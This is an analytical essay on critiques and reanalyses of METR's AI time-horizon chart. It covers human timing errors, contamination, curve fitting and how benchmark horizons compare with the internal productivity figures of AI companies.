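Fast-automation forecasters and the normal-technology authors mostly accept METR's results and disagree about what follows from them. Measurement critics argue that little or nothing follows, because the results are too unreliable or mean too little. Nathan Witkin made the most detailed case in *Against the METR graph*, which Transformer published in January 2026. Witkin's main objection is that METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans are too poor to use. Witkin also objects that the tasks are tidier than real work, and thinks researchers should drop the chart rather than try to repair it. Since then, three reanalyses of METR's data have quantified many of the possible errors.

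### The people METR timed

Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times because they set the chart's vertical axis. For the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. The average person attempted about four tasks, so the same few people set the length of many tasks. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that three such people per task can't represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans", the word METR used in its summary.

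In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated how much it matters that only a few people were timed on each task. Barry compared times where several people had finished the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of about three of the task's typical time. By the same calculation, the average of three people's times usually falls within a factor of about 1.8. METR uses researchers' own estimates where it has no successful timed attempt, and these are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four.

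The estimated length of any one task is therefore rough. But each horizon is calculated from more than 200 tasks, so unrelated errors in their estimated lengths partly cancel. Errors would not cancel this way if the people METR timed were all slow for the same reason, and Witkin gives two reasons they might have been.

METR paid people between $50 and $100 an hour, so a person who took longer earned more. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half the pay for the average time people took, and the fastest person got a further bonus of the full pay for that time. If the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is four hours, someone who succeeds in four hours earns $480, or $120 an hour. Someone who stretches the work to six hours earns $640, but only $107 an hour. The fastest person, finishing in three hours, earns $720, or $240 an hour.

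Working slowly therefore pays only for people who have nothing better to do with the extra time and don't expect to be fastest. Witkin thinks most people had little hope of winning the speed bonus, but with about three people per task, the average person's chance was about one in three. The pay scheme may have lengthened some completion times, but it is weak evidence of a large distortion.

Witkin's other reason is that people were working on unfamiliar problems. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. Witkin combines this with METR's finding that maintainers repaired its software five to 18 times faster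 than outside contractors. On this view, a model credited with a five-hour task might be doing what a well-suited engineer could do in one hour.

That is a fair warning to anyone comparing AI with specialists, but METR set out to measure how long a skilled newcomer takes, and the warning doesn't show that it measured this wrongly. The factor of 18 comes from repairs to code that the maintainers already knew. METR designed its tasks to need little background, so a specialist's advantage on them should be smaller. METR also left out failed attempts, which makes its times too short rather than too long.

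### Why a constant error leaves the doubling time alone

Many defenders of the chart defend the trend rather than the exact horizons. Kwa and colleagues argued in the original paper that their forecast for the coming decade would hold even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, it would move the date when AI reaches any given horizon by about two years.

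The reasoning is simple. Suppose every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks. Each model still solves the same tasks as before, so its horizon halves too. On a logarithmic scale, halving a number means subtracting a fixed amount, since

ln(h / 2) = ln h − ln 2

Every point moves down by the same distance, so the slope stays the same, but the slope changes if the error affects only the longer tasks, as in this invented example of three models released a year apart.

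| | As measured | Every task is really half as long | Only the four-hour tasks are really half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's horizon | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Second model's horizon | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Third model's horizon | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Doublings in two years | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |

In the last column, progress also slows, with the horizon doubling twice in the first year and only once in the second. The measured figures show none of this slowdown.

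Witkin replies to the defenders that METR's errors are uneven in this way. A specialist can't save much time on a two-minute task but could save a lot on one that takes a newcomer eight hours. Witkin expects that if METR had timed more specialists, the measured times for long tasks would have fallen most and the growth curve would have been much shallower.

Barry found another uneven error. Some tasks have the longest recorded times only because somebody overestimated them or worked unusually slowly, so random errors tend to make the top of the scale too long. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5. Barry warned against relying on these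 figures, since the true reduction for the strongest models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. But the direction supports Witkin, because the error lengthens the newest horizons and barely changes the older ones.

Other uneven errors would make METR's chart understate growth. People fail more often on hard tasks, so leaving out failed attempts probably makes those tasks look too short. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, their speed would have the same effect. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the records that would show whether it did. Nobody has shown that the errors in the two directions cancel out, but a critic can't assume that they all exaggerate progress.

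ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, is the most direct test of the human times. It accounted for failures, tasks that nobody finished and the small number of attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of 131 days.

If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by the typical spread between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Barry's separate estimate of that spread is a factor of about 2.2.

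These results settle one of Witkin's complaints, that METR's intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times. Witkin predicted that the missing margins would be "enormous", but including them widened the intervals by only 14%. No such calculation can detect a bias shared by everyone METR recruited, but the factor of 2.3 gives an idea of how much one might matter.

### Public solutions and practised skills

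A model may also succeed because it saw the answer in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in TH1 and checked how METR had classified them. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public problems but no public solutions, which together make up 60% of the 35. If models had memorised some of the answers, their measured horizons would be too long by an unknown amount.

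To test whether memorised answers had driven the results, Barry recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, which make up about 85% of TH1.1. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. If memorisation had driven the results, nearly all of the horizons should have fallen.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as its horizon dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench's machine learning problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from half or less to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is good at making things run better or faster, and that a handful of such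 tasks can change a horizon a lot. This suggests that the model did not cheat, but it also casts doubt on how precise its horizon is.

The test doesn't fully answer Witkin either. Barry counted 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public, a much smaller share than Witkin found. Witkin counted task families in the older set, which may explain some of the gap. A private task can also closely resemble a problem whose solution is on the web.

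Companies could lengthen a model's horizon without leaked answers by training it on problems similar to those in the test. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that just 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time. Most were machine learning problems or cybersecurity contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. AI companies have reasons unrelated to the chart to train models on both.

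Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long. METR had only six tasks of that length, mostly security contests, and in the same post shash42 suspects that Anthropic was then avoiding training that might help attackers. If so, a safety decision shortened the model's measured horizon. Training on security contests gives a model a real skill, so a longer horizon that results from it isn't false. But the chart doesn't show whether a model has improved at long tasks in general or has only practised the kinds METR uses.

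### Whether a longer task is a harder one

Some critics object to the chart's use of human time as its scale, a problem that timing more people per task would not fix. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think this is the chart's flaw. Their 2025 essay, *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the "exemplary care" behind some of METR's work and describes the tasks as interesting and varied. One task calls for a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones. It comes with 3,000 words of instructions and took people almost 24 hours.

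They give the example of counting words, which takes a person an amount of time that depends almost entirely on the length of the passage, and which computers have done almost perfectly for decades. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for about five years. They argue that GPT-4 could have a horizon of 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and 20 minutes on another.

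Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to evaluate AI, points out that a task that takes longer need not be harder. Copying out a telephone directory takes days, for example, but it is easier than a difficult proof that may need only one good idea.

In their October 2026 recalculation of METR's results, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether METR's longer tasks were also harder for AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, rating a task as harder if only the strongest systems succeeded. They then compared difficulty with the time humans needed by fitting a flexible curve to the data.

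Across the whole range, from seconds to 30 hours, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well, but between two and 30 minutes the curve is almost flat. Raji's objection therefore holds only in that part of METR's scale.

The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. Six of the 26 AI systems Nguyen and Fithian studied had horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also checked that their curve wasn't just fitting noise. They hid a fifth of the task families at a time, predicted the results on the hidden tasks, and did better than METR's approach on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

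One of their results bears on Witkin's case, although they don't present it as an answer to Witkin. Their method also gives each AI system an ability score, which they can plot without converting it into hours. After they rescaled the scores to fit METR's, they accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons. The order of the models and the gaps between them therefore depend mainly on which tasks each model solved. More accurate human times would change the labels on the axis much more than the shape of the trend. Whether equal steps in such a score are equal gains in ability is a separate dispute.

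Marcus and Davis are right that a horizon always belongs to a particular set of tasks. METR's own revision cut the first GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. But Marcus and Davis go too far when they conclude that nobody can use the chart to make predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on TH1.1. METR's doubling time of seven months implied that the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, measured about 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5.3. The prediction was too low, but it correctly implied severalfold growth within a year. This doesn't prove that the chart measures anything important, since a scale can behave regularly without doing so, but even that much success would be surprising if the scale were arbitrary.

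### From software to other kinds of work

Marcus and Davis also complain that people apply results about software to everything. They note that METR never claimed in its technical paper that the results applied so broadly, and they blame its blog and social media posts, and the people who shared them, for dropping the qualifications. One popular post predicted, with no support from METR's data, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take over an hour.

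To test how far the pattern extends, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks in July 2025, covering fields such as mathematics and operating a computer through its screen. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows about 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows by about 60%. Horizons grew in every field, but the study gives no single rate that a forecaster could apply to all of them.

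The horizons themselves also differed widely between domains. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) said that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting the screen.

In a reply to readers at Transformer, Witkin argued that the nine benchmarks do not support the original chart, because many of their task lengths are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all nine benchmarks. If nine tests share a flaw, their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine separate confirmations. This is a good argument against treating the study as proof that METR's whole chart is sound. It does less to explain why the doubling times differ so much, since a shared flaw should make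 the tests give similar results.

The method barely works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found little connection between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak connection across a broad range of paid work. A 50% horizon means little in such fields, because the time a task takes a person hardly helps predict whether a model can do it. So Marcus and Davis were right to reject generalizing from software to tasks in general, and the nine-benchmark study supports only the narrower claim that AI has also improved exponentially on several other kinds of test.

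### The choice of curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake. A penalty on steep curves had made every model's success curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. For a weak model, a flatter curve shortens the horizon. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less.

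The mistake was therefore another uneven error, and it made growth look slightly faster than it was. To its credit, METR found the mistake and published it. But the mistake had been in the calculation since the chart first appeared, and it became important only once models could solve most of the tasks.

Barry then looked for other ways the curve might mislead. One test changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few careless failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed the curve to drop more steeply.

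Barry also tried about ten other reasonable ways of fitting the data. Compared with METR's method, they lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Almost all the results stayed inside METR's intervals, but that does little to support METR's method when the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. The trend remains under these other fits. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* had already noted that many different curves still give exponential growth.

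Another objection concerns the 50% standard. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, some people concluded that AI had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the test still had plenty of room to measure progress at success rates of 80% or 95%. Marcus considers reliability the main weakness of generative AI and thinks a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address it "at all".

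The usual answer is that 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons. Barry's results weaken that answer. The method that best predicted results on unseen tasks, among those Barry tried, gave every model an equally steep curve. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it did better than METR's usual method. If every curve is equally steep, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the two must grow at the same rate whatever happens to reliability. METR itself says that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons. There is too little data to show whether models are becoming more reliable on tasks of a given difficulty or just handling harder ones, so Marcus's point is stronger than the complaint that 50% is a low bar.

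Repeating each task helps less than one might expect. According to Nguyen and Fithian, if the runs were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks. The actual figure is 83%. Once a model has succeeded twice at a task, a third success adds little information, so METR would learn more from new tasks than from extra runs of old ones.

In his essay, Marcus also warns against assuming that growth will continue, and compares such forecasts to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to weigh a trillion pounds one day. This is an objection to extending the line, and it would apply even if every point on the chart were accurate.

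### Which claims survive

The claim that AI's horizon on these tasks has grown exponentially is very hard to overturn. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 91-fold on TH1.1, doubling every 4.9 months. If METR overstated the length of tasks that take several hours by 2.3 times as much as tasks that take a few minutes, the real growth would be about 40-fold, with a doubling time of six months. If that factor were 18, the largest gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, the horizon would still have grown fivefold in 32 months, doubling about every 14 months. A factor of 18 is much larger than Witkin's evidence justifies, since maintainers would probably save some time on short tasks too.

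Claims that growth has recently sped up are more fragile. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. That difference would disappear if the human times for the tasks that separate this year's models from last year's were overstated by about 3.3 times as much as those for shorter tasks. METR had to estimate the human times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, and it acknowledges in its January note that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the acceleration it measured in 2025. The best reason to believe in the acceleration is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses no human times, also shows faster progress since 2024.

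A single horizon estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best, and the latest ones are less certain than that. METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Headlines that give a new model's horizon to the minute therefore report mostly noise, and arguments over which of two rival models released in the same month has the longer horizon are mostly about noise too. Witkin's objection to describing the results as what "humans" can do is also valid, because the times come from a few hundred attempts by skilled people whom METR could reach.

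The results from Barry and from Nguyen and Fithian apply to tasks of up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warned that beyond 30 hours, difficulty might rise more slowly or more steeply with length, and that METR's usual method wouldn't reveal the change. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues published results from TH2's longer tasks, for which most of the human times are estimates. GPT-6 Astra's working-week horizon therefore depends on the part of the scale that outsiders have examined least.

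## Whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work

In November 2026, METR put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. That same month, OpenAI estimated that agents working for its researchers finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's tasks were whatever its researchers wanted done, while METR's horizon tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result.

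How well success on tidy tasks predicts success on ordinary work is a crux of the dispute, because the answer would change what one side believes. If horizons on real work are shorter by a fixed factor, the trend still leads to AI that can do most of a researcher's job, only later. If the factor instead grows as models improve, the trend may not lead there at all.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap in METR's original study. They noted that real tasks are rarely scored automatically and often involve other people, limited resources, changing environments and little tolerance for error. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness on 16 features, such as whether the task is novel and whether its environment changes during the work.

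Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau specific to the messier ones. This evidence suggests that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth. A fixed discount for messiness would change forecasts little, since even a tenfold one would delay the trend by only about a year at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

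There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The study scored every task automatically, so even the messy tasks had answers a program could check, and that may be the kind of tidiness that matters most. The data also end in early 2025, before companies had put much money into reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks of that kind. Epoch AI has since found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Performance on tidy and messy tasks could have improved at similar rates until 2025 and at different rates afterwards.

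Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and noticed that agents struggled when they had no feedback on whether they were on the right track, and when they had to seek out information they hadn't been given. In June 2026, METR saw similar problems in a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information (METR 2026). METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

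METR's November update includes tasks meant to test this sort of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By September, METR was already checking Claude Mythos 5.1 with a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR's September summary).

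The judgment tasks show a gap, but not yet whether it is closing. The grades for evaluation designs improved within a year, but nobody can work out a doubling time from two verbal grades, and the graders' tastes affect both. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to establish.

### Developers with and without AI

Another approach is to measure whether AI saves people time at work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, includes this figure alongside the rising horizons.

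Much of the apparent conflict between the slowdown and the best models' 50% horizons, which were then one to two hours, comes from comparing different people's hours. The horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers to the code, but the developers knew their own code. At the ratios METR found between contractors and maintainers, work that takes a newcomer an hour takes a maintainer only three to 12 minutes.

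Checking also takes time. Suppose an agent has an even chance of finishing a one-hour task, and the developer needs ten minutes to give instructions and check the result. Half the time the developer must then do the job by hand, so the average is 10 + 30 = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If instructions and checking take 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes and the agent makes the developer slower. In general an agent saves time only if

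checking time < chance of success × time to do the task by hand

METR's horizons don't measure the left-hand side, so a horizon can be accurate even if the agent is a nuisance to use.

In August 2025, METR (2025) tried to reconcile the slowdown with its time horizons. It found that agents did much worse when people judged all of their output than when a program ran tests on it. Code can work and still lack documentation, lack tests of its own, or be too untidy to maintain. Work with these faults isn't necessarily worthless, since they may be quick to fix, but somebody has to fix them.

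The 19% slowdown in the original trial isn't evidence about current models, because it was measured with tools that nobody would choose today. METR's 2026 update estimated that AI sped up work by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI, so those tasks were left out. If AI helps most on those tasks, the estimate understates how useful it is. METR has been looking for other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records, according to its February 2026 progress report. The update doesn't prove a large speed-up, since it measured a small one and the correction is a matter of judgment.

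### Records from inside the companies

AI companies can study ordinary work on a far larger scale than METR can, because their own researchers give agents tasks all day. OpenAI's November figures are the most detailed. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished with no human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

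OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company produced an earlier set of these figures. An AI agent classified past sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish, and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the November bands also rest on estimated human effort.

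Dropping the uncertain cases probably skews OpenAI's sample towards work that is easy to check, because the hardest work to classify is likely to be the messiest, such as a vague question whose answer nobody has confirmed. The sample is still closer to real work than METR's. The AI classifier may also overrate or underrate another AI's output, and nobody outside the company has checked whether it does.

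The September report adds that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The four to eight hours are the time a person would need, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time agents took. An agent may have finished much faster. OpenAI's September success rates include tasks completed with human help, whereas its November percentages cover only tasks that agents finished alone, so the two sets of rates can't be combined into one series.

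In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the success rates if "can" means that the system sometimes succeeds at such tasks. An intern who finished a third of the day-long tasks without help would be useful if the supervisor had time to check the work, but otherwise would be a liability.

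#### How delegation changes the figures

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. The Rundown AI notes that better choices could explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely by type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

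If researchers delegated only those two types of work, in equal amounts, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to three quarters of the total, the same agents would succeed 66% of the time.

The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved, because people who see an agent succeed tend to give it something harder next time. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. OpenAI could separate the change in agents' ability from the change in tasks by running an old model and a new one on the same set of past requests. Until someone does that, the doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the agents themselves improved.

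Figures of this sort don't cover work that researchers never hand over to agents. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

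These same researchers use agents heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. An agent that fails at most long tasks can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot and several agents can run at once.

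#### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has also begun to publish internal data, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

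The remaining 12% and OpenAI's 46% have different denominators, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean a far worse result. OpenAI counts tasks that someone chose to give an agent, while Google DeepMind counts changes to its code. Google DeepMind also classes a change as needing a human whether an engineer redesigned it or supplied a single correction.

Anthropic uses a third definition. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and longer tasks count for more in the estimate. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Nobody can rank the three companies from these numbers. Anthropic's rise is too steep to be just noise, but a definition with a threshold makes change look more sudden than it is, because a model that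 goes from doing 45% of a task to doing 55% is then counted as leading the whole task.

### Ramez Naam's comparison

Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the time-horizon chart is badly misleading about what AI can do at work. Naam estimates each company's internal 80% horizon, the length of real task that its agents complete successfully 80% of the time. For comparison, Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. For matched models, the test-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

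Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with the 80% horizon of the leading models of 1 September 2026, which converts from their scores to 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

OpenAI's success rates point to a horizon of roughly twelve minutes, which sounds implausibly short for agents that often finish half a day's work. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two bands, using their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task lengths.

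| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the bands. Still, 16 minutes is close enough to Naam's 12 to show that the low figure isn't an artifact of Naam's method. The table also suggests that the size of the gap depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is about 18 times the internal horizon for October, roughly half Naam's ratio.

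#### Objections to the comparison

Naam's essay addresses three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure, because it isn't measured in hours and every horizon Naam draws from it depends on a conversion. This objection counts against the largest ratios. METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, not 26.7. The objection counts less against the ratio of 33, which, multiplied by 12 minutes, gives a test-based horizon of 6.6 hours, just below the range METR's measurements would suggest.

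Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But a lead would help explain only the comparison with the leading models. It wouldn't affect the matched comparison, which sets each company's models against that company's own work. The objection would apply there only if Anthropic's agents lose less ability than others do when they move from benchmarks to real work, and no public data show whether they do.

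The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR removes tasks with faulty instructions or scoring, but researchers at work ask for things nobody could deliver, because a file is missing, the idea is wrong, or the request contradicts itself. A few such tasks shorten an 80% horizon disproportionately. The next table shows how a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes is affected by adding impossible tasks at every length.

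| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 15% | 1 hour 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 3 minutes | None, because success never reaches 80% |

If one task in ten were impossible, a true 14-fold gap would look like a 33-fold gap on this curve. Agents would still be able to do less at work than in tests, but Naam's ratio would be more than double the true gap.

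Impossible tasks may also explain why the 80% horizon at OpenAI barely moved between March and October. Naam treats slow growth since June as a sign that real ability lags further behind the forecasts every month. Yet over the longer period the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not dramatically slower than METR's 3.6 months. If impossible tasks limit the success rate, better agents will hardly lengthen the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon will keep growing. Careless mistakes by the agents would produce the same pattern, and in that case Naam would be right about reliability. Success rates on very short tasks would help distinguish the two explanations, provided someone checked whether a person could have done better on the failed tasks.

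A difference in units may account for more of the gap than any of these. METR's hours measure how long a skilled newcomer would take. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, they will be much shorter for the same work. At the ratios METR found for its own software, work that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is near the bottom of that range.

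This undercuts Naam's claim that the charts are wrong, since METR has always described its hours as the time a newcomer would need. But it supports the practical warning, because readers who take "a working week" to mean a colleague's week overestimate the agents by a factor of five or more.

### Why success falls with length

To carry a 50% horizon over to work that needs 80% or 99% reliability, one has to know how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human work a task contains. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then

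S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. If an agent has an even chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

To find the horizon for some other chance of success p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

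t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.32h, and for p = 0.99 it gives about h/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. The 99% horizon would reach 40 hours about six doublings later. That would take 22 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or three and a half years at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling.

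Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, failing any step fails the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. This explanation is appealing because it uses only one number per agent, while METR's curve uses two. Judging by eye, Ord found that it fit METR's original data about as well as METR's curve did.

The half-life model fits less well at higher reliability. It predicts 80% horizons of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 15 and 25 minutes. Human results depart from the model far more. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4%, which is even further from the human result.

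OpenAI's figures don't fit either. Squaring the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours predicts 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reported 35%. For March, the same method predicts 5%, but OpenAI reported 13%.

Ord has since changed position, concluding in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, an agent that gets through the first hours of a project without failing becomes more reliable for the rest of it.

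Zhao shows that time-horizon curves can't establish that an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks looks the same. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two types of task, with a half-life of 16 hours on one type and one hour on the other. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 8% success at eight hours. The agent manages 36%, nearly all of it on the easier type, even though its risk per minute never falls on any task.

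The two explanations lead an employer to different decisions. It makes sense to give agents longer projects if the risk of failure falls as work proceeds, but if tasks merely differ in difficulty, the employer should find out which ones the agent can do. Some evidence favours the second explanation. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was only about 2.4 times shorter than for a single success. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, METR's curve would make it five to nine times shorter. An agent that has done a task once is therefore more likely to do it again than its average success rate suggests, at least on tasks like METR's.

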